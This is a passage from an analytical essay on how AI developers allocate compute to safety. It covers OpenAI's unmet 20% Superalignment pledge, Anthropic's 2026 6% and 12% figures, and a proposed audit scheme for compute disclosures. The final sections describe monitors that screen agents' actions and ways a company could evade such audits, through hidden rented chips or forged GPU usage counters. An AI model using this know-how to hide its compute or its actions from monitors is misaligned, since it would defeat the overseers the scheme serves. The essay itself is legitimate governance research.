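OpenAI may have used the phrase "AI safety" in its answer because the senators had used it first, but that doesn't explain "always intended", which is a claim about what OpenAI had meant in 2023.

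Kwon's phrase "multi-year period" also removed the only deadline. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI has until July 2027 to provide a fifth of the compute it had secured four years earlier, and Stein-Perlman accepts that the literal commitment doesn't require it to give safety any compute before then. Fortune's reporting can show that one team didn't receive the compute. Showing that OpenAI had missed the total would require knowing how much compute it had secured in July 2023, how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment across all teams, and how much more it will use by July 2027.

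## Compute allocated and compute used

Kwon's letter and the complaints from the Superalignment team could both be accurate, because a company can promise one amount of compute, budget another and use a third. The evidence about OpenAI's pledge comes from different stages, from promise to use.

### From the promise to the experiment

Suppose the imaginary developer, with its fleet of 1,000 units, has pledged 20% of that capacity to safety research. Three months later, the pledge might look like this:

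| Stage | Units | Share of the fleet | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledged | 200 | 20% | A public announcement |
| Budgeted | 100 | 10% | An internal budget for the quarter |
| Budgeted, plus extra granted on request | 100 | 10% | Requests and replies, perhaps only in emails |
| Reachable in the job queue | 70 | 7% | Priority settings and waiting times |
| Used | 56 | 5.6% | A log of jobs, with chips and hours |
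| Used on suitable chips | 28 | 2.8% | The same log, if it lists the type of chip |

The largest loss happens when managers turn the pledge into a budget. They have more requests than chips, and a pledge without a schedule doesn't set an amount for this quarter. They allocate 100 units, then refuse the safety team's request for 50 more for a new project. Approving it would have given the team 150, so this stage can also add compute. A refused request is also useful evidence that the team wanted more than it had. Without one, an outsider can't easily tell whether a team was short of chips or had no use for them.

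A budget often lets the team submit jobs, up to some limit, to a scheduler (the program that decides which waiting job runs next) rather than reserving particular chips. A big training run or a product launch may have a higher priority. If such jobs take 30 of the team's 100 units on average, 70 remain. If the team uses 80% of those, it uses 56 units, and the other 14 sit idle between jobs. If half of the 56 units are on chips too old for the team's main experiments, 28 units go to the work that the developer had in mind when it made the pledge.

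A manager can change how much compute the team uses by changing the priority setting, without changing its budget. Putting safety jobs first would let the team reach all 100 units, and it would use 80 if it still used 80% of what it could reach. Getting the same usage by raising the budget alone would take about 143 units. If a lower priority let the team reach only 40 units, it would use 32, even though the budget document would still list 100.

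The safety share also depends on how much of their compute budget other teams use. If the rest of the research staff have a budget of 400 units and use 90% of it, safety has 20% of the research budget but accounts for 13.5% of the research compute used.

Sometimes a team uses more compute than it was allocated. Many clusters let low-priority jobs run on idle chips, for example between two large training runs. A safety team with small jobs and researchers who can wait could get a lot of compute this way, and it would appear only in the job log.

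### Small teams and old chips

A team may also not use all the chips it has access to. Suppose 25 researchers each run five experiments a week, and each experiment uses 64 chips for ten hours. Averaged over the week, each researcher uses about 19 chips and the whole team about 480. If the company gave them 10,000 chips, they would use less than 5%. To use all of them with the same number of experiments, they would need to make each experiment about 21 times as large.

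Larger experiments need engineers who can keep a job running across thousands of chips, and those engineers are probably busy with the company's main training runs. A team can also use more compute by testing hundreds of variants of one experiment automatically, or by letting AI agents design and run experiments. Agents make a big compute budget much easier to use now than it was in 2023, when Leike was still waiting for an automated alignment researcher.

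Research demand is also uneven. A team might need 2,000 chips for two weeks, then hardly any while it studies the results. That averages about 308 chips over a 13-week quarter. With a steady 308 chips, the same experiment would take the whole quarter, if it could run on so few chips at all. A team with that steady allocation would look well supplied in a yearly summary.

If managers review compute budgets every quarter, they have a reason to cut the budget of a team that leaves half of its compute unused. Researchers can avoid a cut by filling the queue with low-value jobs. So the share of its compute that a team uses doesn't prove whether it had enough good experiments or too many chips.

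The age of the chips matters most for experiments on large models. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory. It fits on 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, like the H100, but needs 32 of the older data-centre chips that have only 32 gigabytes. The chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, and older clusters tend to have slower connections. Training the model takes several times more memory than storing it.

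An old cluster is good enough for many experiments on small models, including a lot of interpretability research. But a team that wants to know whether a method controls the company's strongest model has to run that model, and more old chips won't help if the company's engineers have adapted the model only to the newest ones.

The older A100 has about a third of the H100's peak speed. If a fleet has equal numbers of each and a team holds 2% of the chips, all of them A100s, the team has about 1% of the fleet's peak operations.

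### What the Superalignment team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune on 21 May 2024, gives the fullest account of the team's compute. Sutskever and Leike had just left OpenAI, and the company had told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and would move them to other work.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn anonymously that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute. They said the team instead got a far smaller amount through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. All of them said the team never had anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. The announcement used the same total, so later growth in OpenAI's compute does not affect the comparison.

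OpenAI's researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, chips beyond their budget for projects that came up between quarterly meetings. According to Kahn's sources, the company's leaders routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati replied to Kahn's requests for comment.

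The refusals rule out the most innocent explanation for the small budget, that 25 people couldn't use more, but they don't show that the team could have used the full 20%. Leike had said in August 2023 that existing alignment methods weren't ready to run at scale, and Kahn doesn't report how many chips the team asked for. One source told him that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one.

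One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never had clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team didn't know whether it meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth. For a developer with 100 units of capacity on the day of the pledge, the first version totals 80 unit-years and the second 20. If the third also totals 20, the developer would have to provide 14 to 17 of those unit-years in the last year. A team that received 1% or 2% in its first year would be badly short under the first version but on schedule under the third.

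A large part of the problem seems to be that OpenAI made a four-year promise but carried it out through a quarterly process, with no agreed amount for any quarter. The team's leaders therefore had to argue for the compute again every quarter, which would have meant about 16 times over the full four years. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to win those arguments.

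Sutskever's influence ended in November 2023, when he voted with other board members to fire Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. He remained an employee until May 2024 but never came back to work, and the sources denied reports that he was still leading the team remotely.

Five of the sources said the team's access to compute got worse after the attempt to remove Altman. One disputed that and said the team had faced the same problems from the beginning. Access could have been poor from the start and then worsened, but the two accounts suggest different causes. If the shortage began in July 2023, OpenAI probably never budgeted for the pledge. If it began in November, the company may have started to keep the promise and stopped when the team lost its advocate.

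Leike's public statement fits the majority's version slightly better. In posts on X after his resignation, he wrote that "over the past few months" his team had been "sailing against the wind", that it was sometimes "struggling for compute", that its research was getting harder to do, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In the passages Kahn quotes, he didn't mention the 20% or accuse OpenAI of breaking the pledge, but he had co-led the team and described its compute shortage under his own name.

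Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in their reply and said safety work had to keep improving with each new model. They described an approach based more on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical ways to make later ones safe. In the parts of the reply that Kahn reports, they didn't dispute the shortage. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, and it didn't immediately respond to questions from Quartz, a business news site that repeated his findings.

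### The New Yorker's 1 to 2%

In an April 2026 New Yorker article about Altman, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that the team's actual resources were "between one and two per cent of the company's compute", according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. A researcher on the team said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

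Farrow and Marantz also reported that the researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but in the quoted passage it does not address the 1 to 2% figure.

The newsletter Tech Brew wrote in its summary of the article that the team got 1% to 2% "on the oldest hardware". The summary omits the word "most" and the fact that the remark about hardware came from one researcher.

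"The company's compute" doesn't specify a total or a date, so it could mean OpenAI's fleet in July 2023 or the much larger one it had when it closed the team. The next table estimates the size of the pledge under each reading, again assuming that OpenAI had 50,000 H100-equivalents running in July 2023 and that its fleet grew fourfold a year. Based on the July 2023 fleet, the pledge would be 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 2,500 if it meant a fifth of one year's output spread over four years.

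| Fleet that the 1–2% refers to | Team's compute, H100-equivalents | Compared with 10,000 | Compared with 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 500–1,000 | 5–10% | 20–40% |
| Average until mid-May 2024 | 970–1,940 | 10–19% | 39–78% |
| Mid-May 2024 | 1,670–3,330 | 17–33% | 67–133% |

Comparing 1 to 2% with 20% therefore exaggerates the shortfall if the pledge covered only capacity already running. Because OpenAI's fleet was growing, 10,000 H100-equivalents would have been about 10% of its average size over those months. The team still got no more than a third of that amount in any row. If chips on order counted as secured, as Leike said they did, and OpenAI had already ordered everything that arrived that year, 20% is the right comparison and the team got at most a tenth of its share.

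The table counts the team's chips at full value. If Farrow and Marantz's sources were counting chips, and most of those chips were old, the team's share of operations would have been smaller. If they were counting dollars or operations, the figure already accounts for the chips' age. "Actual resources" could also mean either the compute allocated to the team or the compute it used.

According to the article, the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. That fits the earlier estimate of $700 million for capacity running in July 2023, or about $2.5 billion including chips on order.

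Farrow and Marantz also described an exchange in which Leike complained to Murati about the compute, and she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is what she said, at least one of the executives who decided on the team's compute wasn't trying to deliver the 20%. It is less clear whether she meant 20% of the July 2023 fleet or 20% of everything OpenAI had. On the same assumptions, the first would have taken only about 6% of OpenAI's capacity by May 2024, which sounds painful but possible, while the second would have been far harder to give up.

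The pledge may have been useful to OpenAI even without the compute. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". This especially angers thezvi, a strong critic of Altman, who argues that people acted on a promise that was OpenAI's own idea, and that the company then told them it had never been realistic.

According to the same article, Altman had talked earlier in 2023 about endowing a prize, then argued for an in-house team instead. Money paid into a prize fund would have left OpenAI's control and created a clear financial record. Compute for an internal team stayed in the company's budget, and managers could reduce it each quarter without telling anyone outside.

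### The Musk trial

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, might have produced better evidence. That January, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever and Murati. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reviews them. A quarterly compute budget or a refused request for compute from 2023 would be stronger evidence than anything in the press accounts.

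The reported testimony was mostly not about compute. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Murati's deposition about Altman telling her that lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) covers Sutskever's testimony about Altman's honesty. Sutskever also confirmed that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the November 2023 vote, so he already had doubts about Altman when OpenAI announced the pledge. This is consistent with what one source told Kahn, that the compute problems were there from the start. But it is weak evidence, because nothing in the testimony indicates that the people setting the budgets knew of Sutskever's doubts.

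Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, came closest to the subject. She testified that the company had shifted its focus from research towards products and had closed both her team and the Superalignment team. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial AI products needed large amounts of compute, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. In that account, she gave no figure for safety's share of compute. She also said the Superalignment team ended in late 2024, but Kahn reported its closure within days in May, so his date is probably right.

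The judge had warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by questions about the dangers of AI, ABC News reported. After three weeks, the jury decided that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The court therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI had kept its promises about safety, so the verdict supports neither side of the argument about compute.

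### How strong the evidence is

The case against OpenAI rests mainly on anonymous sources. They were in a good position to know what the team received, since researchers find out quickly when a request for chips fails. They were probably less sure of the company's total compute, which few employees need to know. The claim that the team received far less than promised is therefore more reliable than the 1 to 2% figure.

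Some of Kahn's sources may have been bitter about the closure of the team. But Kahn wrote that they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, because OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back the equity of people who criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never done this and was changing the paperwork. Still, those fears gave the sources a reason not to invent a story about GPU budgets.

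Kahn's half-dozen sources and the New Yorker's four may include the same people, so they can't be counted as ten separate witnesses. Quartz and Tech Brew only repeated others' findings. Still, the accounts agree, and Leike has publicly confirmed part of the story.

OpenAI's account consists of the 2024 letter, Altman's post and the denial about the hardware, none of which gives an amount of compute. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep such numbers secret, so leaving them out isn't an admission. But OpenAI could have answered Kahn's main claim by giving the team's share of July 2023 compute as a percentage, which wouldn't have revealed the size of its fleet.

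On this evidence, the Superalignment team very likely didn't get 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the pledge was to the team, OpenAI broke it even if it had planned to deliver most of the compute in later years, because it closed the team after ten and a half months. At 1 to 2% of the average fleet, the team had received roughly 2 to 4% of the four-year total by then, or 8 to 17% on the reading of the pledge that requires the least compute.

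The fuller wording would also count other teams' work on superintelligence alignment, which the accounts don't cover. For OpenAI to have been on an even schedule during the first year, those teams would have had to use about four to nine times as much compute on the problem as the team OpenAI created for it. That is hard to believe, given that the company was refusing the dedicated team's requests. It is possible, because a large training run that used an alignment method might count, but there is no public sign that OpenAI counted one.

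Reports about 2023 and 2024 can't show whether OpenAI will have delivered the whole amount by July 2027, but there are some reasons to doubt that it will. Altman and Brockman described a shift towards testing current models after Leike left. In 2026, Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", and when the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." A representative's offhand remark is weak evidence about compute, though it would be surprising from a company in the middle of its largest investment in existential safety.

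Kwon's version of the pledge, which covers AI safety work across the company, is the hardest to test. Human-feedback training, misuse classifiers and agent monitoring could plausibly use 10,000 H100-equivalents without any special effort. If OpenAI counts them, it may be right that it is upholding the commitment it described to the senators. What Kahn's sources told him about one team's budget would not contradict that.

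## What Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026

Outsiders cannot tell how much of its Superalignment pledge OpenAI has delivered, because it has published neither the total compute nor a record of its use. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a small part of such a record. Five days earlier, Amodei had called on AI companies to slow down, and Anthropic now proposed three measurements to show outsiders how fast the companies are moving: how much of a developer's research its own models do, how closely it supervises its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

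### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Soni reported for Reuters that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research from 13 to 20 July went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, safety's share was 12%. Anthropic called the figures conservative because, when compute advanced safety and capability equally, it had counted that compute as capability work. *אנתרופיק מציגה*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, describes the measurement as a snapshot.

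According to Infobae, safety work here includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations. Anthropic added that safety research usually needs less compute than the large training runs behind leading models, which is a fair reason not to expect safety's share of compute to match its importance. But this would also be true of a company that neglected safety, so it doesn't help a reader decide whether 6% is enough.

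The 12% is safety's share of the compute that AI-led research used, which is a different total from the 6%'s. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the company counts work as led by Claude when Claude does most of a task from start to finish after a general instruction, with a person supervising. Anthropic used that definition to measure how much research Claude does, and may have used a slightly different one for the compute figure.

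Together, the two percentages limit how much of Anthropic's research compute AI-led work can have used. Call that share a. Safety projects led by AI then took 0.12 × a of all research compute. They can't have taken more than the 0.06 that went to safety in total, so a was at most about half. The rest of the research gave safety this share of its compute:

(0.06 − 0.12a) ÷ (1 − a)

If AI-led work used 10% of research compute, 5.3% of the compute for human-led research went to safety. If AI-led work used 26%, which was Claude's share of the work in August, that share was 3.9%, and AI-led projects accounted for about half of all safety compute.

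The gap between 6% and 12% could arise even if safety and capabilities researchers hand work to agents equally readily. Big training runs are probably led by people and are almost entirely capabilities work, so leaving them out raises safety's share of the remaining compute. If big runs took half of a developer's research compute, leaving them out would raise safety's share from 6% to 12%.

### What Anthropic stated and what it left out

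The 6% figure is much better specified than anything OpenAI has published about its pledge. It measures compute used, so refused requests and unspent budgets don't affect it. It compares safety compute with total research compute from the same week, so the baseline can't become outdated.

Anthropic's rule for mixed work is less strict than "conservative" suggests. A job that helps safety and capabilities equally counts as capabilities, which implies that a job helping safety slightly more counts entirely as safety. Dean and Larsen would count both jobs as capabilities compute, so Anthropic's safety share would probably be lower by their definition. It would be higher if Anthropic had split the ties evenly.

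It is also unclear whether the 6% includes the monitors that watch Anthropic's own agents. They screen every action before an agent carries it out, and made more than a billion decisions in August. Infobae's examples of safety work don't include monitoring, while Ghaffary describes all of the compute as going to monitoring.

The figure's biggest weakness is that it covers only one week. Anthropic published it two months later and presumably chose the week itself. A developer that gave safety 6% in one week and 3% in the other 51 would average 3.1% over the year. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and it has promised to publish the measurements regularly, which would show whether the week was typical if they cover enough weeks. Until someone outside the company checks the job records, readers also have to trust how Anthropic classified the work.

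Anthropic didn't give the size of the total, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. Tom's Hardware's figures from the S-1 put the cost of training, research and internal use at $5.93 billion or more in the first half of 2026, which is at least $228 million a week. Safety's 6% share of that is about $14 million. Spending then grew quickly, and Epoch AI puts total compute spending for the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. If two-thirds of that again went to training, research and internal use, a week's safety compute would have cost about $30 million. Both estimates are about 4% of everything Anthropic spent on compute.

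The same method gives Anthropic roughly 47,000 H100-equivalents for safety, which is 6% of two-thirds of the 1.19 million or so it had at the end of 2025. Its fleet was probably larger by July. OpenAI's pledge came to 10,000 H100-equivalents on the assumptions used earlier, so Anthropic's 6% was probably several times as much compute as OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of an older total. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, because its figure covers safety work in general while the pledge covered only superintelligence alignment.

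### How press reports changed the figures

Ghaffary's Bloomberg article said that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went toward safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported the 6% correctly but misreported the 12% as the share of research compute that AI-driven research used.

| Account | What the 6% is a share of | What the 12% means | Work counted |
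|---|---|---|---|
| Soni | Compute for AI research | Safety's share of research done by AI | Safety work |
| Infobae | Compute for AI research | Safety's share of research guided by AI agents | Alignment, interpretability, evaluations |
| Globes | Compute for AI research | Safety's share of AI-led research | Safety |
| Ghaffary | Computing resources | Top of a range from 6% | Safety monitoring |
| EconoTimes | Compute for AI research | AI-driven research's share of all research | Safety work |

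Someone who reads only Bloomberg's version could easily think that up to 12% of all of Anthropic's compute goes to safety. That would be about 18% of its research compute, or $41 million a week at the spending rate of the first half of the year, compared with the $14 million estimated above.

The range is misleading even for a reader who knows that the total is research compute. It starts at 6%, which is the average for all of Anthropic's research. Safety's share of AI-led research was higher than that, so its share of research led by people must have been lower. If AI-led research used 26% of the compute, safety's share was 12% of that part and 3.9% of the rest. The range leaves out the 3.9%, which would apply to most of the compute.

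EconoTimes almost certainly misread the 12%, since Soni, Infobae and Globes all describe it as a safety share. The mistake is easy to make because "12% of AI-led research compute" and "AI-led research, 12% of compute" differ by little more than word order. But the misreading leaves out the difference in safety share between the two kinds of research and adds an unsupported figure for how much compute AI-led research uses.

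The mistake could matter for policy. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed ways to use such figures, including reserving compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Suppose a regulator proposed limiting agents to 20% of research compute. The agents' real share could have been anywhere up to about half, and if it were half, a developer would have to take away more than half of their compute to comply. Someone who believed the share was 12% would think the developer was already well under the limit.

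### OpenAI's majority, overhead and shift

OpenAI's statements in 2026 are harder to interpret, partly because each one measures something different. In February, the Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cited 10 current and former employees who said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this, saying that long-term, foundational research still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment".

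If Chen meant all of OpenAI's compute, his claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, in which research and training together made up only about half of the company's compute spending in 2025. That half also includes the work of building the next ChatGPT model. He may have meant the majority of research compute, or the split may have changed by February. Either way, foundational research isn't the same as safety research, so the share of compute devoted to safety can't be derived from his statement.

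The employees' account is more informative about how OpenAI allocates compute. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits", and people close to the company said those who didn't work on language models often had requests refused or got too little to test their ideas. The Superalignment team had described much the same problem two years earlier, so its difficulty getting compute may have been partly what any group outside the company's main projects faced.

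In August, OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models and said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Overhead is measured relative to the work it applies to, so its share of total compute is smaller. If a job takes 100 GPU-hours and its monitor takes another 20, monitoring is 16.7% of the total.

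Monitoring's share of a company's compute depends on which jobs have monitors. The imaginary developer has 470 units of research compute outside its safety team. If the overhead applied to all of it, monitoring would need 94 units, more than three times what the safety team uses. If it applied to a tenth, monitoring would need about nine units.

The 20% happens to match the percentage in OpenAI's Superalignment pledge, but it doesn't show that OpenAI kept the pledge, which was for research into aligning superintelligence. Developing a new monitor might count as that research, but running it on every job afterwards looks more like routine operations.

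The overhead also helps show what Anthropic's 6% includes. If Anthropic's monitors added about 20% to all its research compute, they would take far more than 6% of the total. So its monitoring must have a much lower overhead, apply to a smaller part of its compute, or not be counted in the 6%. The overhead may well be lower, since checking what an agent is about to do probably takes less compute than training a model.

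In September, Chen said that 5 to 10% of compute had moved from training new models to safety work. This figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 6%, because it measures how much safety's compute rose after a decision, while Anthropic's measures safety's share during one week. A company that started from almost nothing can make a large shift and still give safety a small share, and a company that already gave safety a fifth of its research compute might not need to shift anything.

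The imaginary developer shows how much the missing information matters. It has 1,000 units of compute and uses 500 for research, including 60 for the final training run. It now moves "5 to 10%" from other research to safety, so its research compute stays at 500 units.

| What the 5–10% is a share of | Units moved | Safety's share of research compute afterwards, if it was 1% before | If it was 6% before |
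|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet | 50–100 | 11–21% | 16–26% |
| Research compute | 25–50 | 6–11% | 11–16% |
| The final training run | 3–6 | 1.6–2.2% | 6.6–7.2% |

The same statement is consistent with a final share of 1.6% or 26%. If Chen's total was research compute, safety must have had at least 5% of it just after the shift. That figure is comparable with Anthropic's only if both companies count the same work as safety. If OpenAI included its new monitoring, for example, some of the 5 to 10% might be the same compute as the 20% overhead, and adding the two would count it twice.

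The minimum also holds only while the chips stay with safety and the fleet doesn't grow enough to push their share below it. If the chips came from training runs that OpenAI had paused, they might go back when training resumed. OpenAI could let readers work out safety's share after the move by publishing the share before it and the total it used, and could then update the figure every quarter.

### Anthropic's share prospectus and the METR report

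Anthropic's S-1 mainly adds the dollar amounts behind the estimates above. The figures that Tom's Hardware took from it combine Anthropic's own use of Claude with training and research, so the total that the 6% is a share of remains approximate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post by the blogger thezvi, covers an argument from soon after the filing. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, had criticised Anthropic for, among other things, its compute deals and its heavy use of compute to speed up AI research.

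Amodei replied that this was ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as supporting a California law, filtering biology requests aggressively and delaying a model called Mythos. These may well have been larger sacrifices than a few percent of research compute, but none is an amount of compute, so the list doesn't address the complaint about how the chips are used.

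Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Anthropic gave it internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR asked whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Neither question was about how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

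METR's answer still affects how to interpret a safety share. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that AI was helping with the research. If so, each unit of research compute now produces more than it did, and the gain may differ between fields. If AI help doubled the output of capabilities compute but raised the output of safety compute by only 50%, a steady 6% safety share would produce a quarter less safety research relative to capabilities research than before. AI could also help safety research more, and Anthropic's 12% is perhaps weak evidence that it does.

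METR warned that the speed-up might not extend to messier tasks, and much safety research is messy. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defending the redactions. He wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods but a weaker one for hiding safety's share of compute, which would tell competitors very little about how to build a model.

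In its next announcement, on 30 November, Anthropic measured the change by number of staff. It said it would start pre-training its next leading model in January instead of November. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

A large change in staff may hardly affect the compute share. In the earlier example of a team running ordinary experiments, each researcher used about 19 chips, so 100 more such researchers would use about 1,900, or less than 0.2% of a fleet of a million. Security work would use even fewer. The delay could have a much bigger effect. If the imaginary developer postponed its final run and used the 60 units to serve customers, safety's share of research compute would rise from 6% to 6.8% without any new safety research.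 If it gave them to the safety team, the share would rise to 18%.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

The other large American developers joined the September argument about slowing down, but their remarks quoted in the press didn't include compute figures. Globes reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI's parent company, supported Amodei's call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said AI labs should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make sure their models are safe, according to Ghaffary.

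Outsiders can therefore use Epoch AI's fleet estimates to judge roughly how much computing power these companies have, but not how much of it goes to safety. If the companies published a percentage like Anthropic's, it would be easiest to convert into a number of chips at SpaceXAI. The conversion would be harder at Google DeepMind or Meta, where outsiders are guessing at the size of the lab's own fleet.

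## How a safety share could be measured and audited

Every figure in the last section came from the company it described, and nobody outside the company could check it. Dean and Larsen propose a procedure, Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD), that would let an independent auditor check such figures. They designed it mainly to verify a cap on the compute a company spends making its models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, by about a year. They published the proposal quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

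### From a job log to a published figure

The company first builds a database of all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours. Each job's entry lists the user, the type of chip, the time it ran and other details that depend on the type of work.

| Type of job | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets, the jobs and agents it started, and the agent that started it |
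| Serving customers | Model, amount of text, transcript, and whether the conversation feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | The same as for customers, plus any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Model, amount of text, transcript, and the jobs it watches |

The company would leave out transcripts where it has agreed not to store the conversation.

The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start a lot of work themselves. If a safety researcher asks an agent to test a new monitor and the agent launches 40 experiments, an auditor can trace all 40 back to that request. The log should also show when an account that the company lists under customer service launches training experiments.

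Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. Suppose its safety team used 100,000 hours on H100s and its other researchers used 100,000 hours on Google's TPUv7s, each of which counts as about 2.3 H100s. Safety's share is 50% in raw hours and 30% after conversion. Dean and Larsen want the company to publish its conversion ratios. They don't ask it to publish the hours on each type of chip, which a reader would also need to convert by price or memory bandwidth instead.

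The company then uses AI systems and people to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, under Dean and Larsen's strict definition of capabilities. A log entry won't always be enough to classify a job. For example, Dean and Larsen's sample database includes a 12,400 GPU-hour job that runs a file called "evals.py" on a dataset called "rl-envs-v2". The job could be a safety test, a test of the model's coding ability, or a run of practice tasks that the company will later use in training. Someone would have to read the code, and perhaps ask the person who wrote it.

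Finally, the company estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips it keeps ready in case others fail, downtime, and new racks it hasn't started using. Idle chips don't appear in a log of jobs, so the company can estimate their hours by subtracting the logged hours from the hours its chips could have delivered. Any mistake in the inventory of chips then becomes a mistake in the idle figure.

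The company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with a description of its method, an estimate of its error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.

### The example disclosure

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a company that isn't slowing down. It uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers, 4% for classifiers that check for misuse and 4% for other research, while 7% is idle. Another 2% goes to customer traffic that the company later trains on. In one caption, they include this 2% in the 19%, but the numbers add up to 100% only if it is separate, so customers get 21%.

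The 4% for other research is the closest thing in the disclosure to a safety share. In the second example, capabilities research drops to 19% and other research rises to 11%.

| Other research as a share of | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet | 4% | 11% |
| Compute in use | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Research compute | 5.9% | 36.7% |

Other research gets 2.75 times as much compute in the second example, but its share of research compute grows more than sixfold, mostly because total research compute shrinks. If the company had moved all the freed chips to customers and left other research at 4% of the fleet, that share would still have risen to 17%. A company that slows down should publish both shares so that readers can tell how much of the increase is extra safety work.

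The 5.9% is close to the 6% that Anthropic reported for one week in July, but Anthropic's rule for mixed work was looser than Dean and Larsen's.

### How a figure could mislead

According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), an auditor has to check both that the compute it can see follows the claimed split and that the company isn't using other compute the auditor can't see.

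A company could keep compute out of its reported fleet by renting chips that it doesn't list or paying another firm to run experiments. It could also do its research with another company's AI model, and that company's accounts would list the chips used as serving customers. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report state that the company does none of these things. A company with hidden chips would then be making a false claim rather than leaving something out, although the statement wouldn't help anyone find the chips.

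The auditor could also compare the company's inventory with its rental contracts, payments and electricity use. Outside estimates of the fleet are a weaker check. Epoch AI describes its figures for leading developers as more tentative than its usual data, and its interval for OpenAI is so wide that OpenAI could leave a tenth of its fleet out of the inventory and the total would still fall well within that interval.

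Someone could also alter the log. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even advanced chips such as the H100 have no built-in way to keep a sealed record of their use, and anyone with full control of the host computer can reset or forge the chip's counters. An auditor who reads the company's database therefore has to trust software that the company runs.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a stronger check, in which devices attached to the network cables would capture evidence of which jobs ran. The company would keep that evidence and give the auditor only a signed hash of each record, a short code calculated from its contents. If the company later changed a record, its hash would change too, so the auditor would notice. The auditor could then pick records at random, and the company would have to load the originals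 into a secure computing environment that both sides trust. That environment would release only a result in an agreed format.

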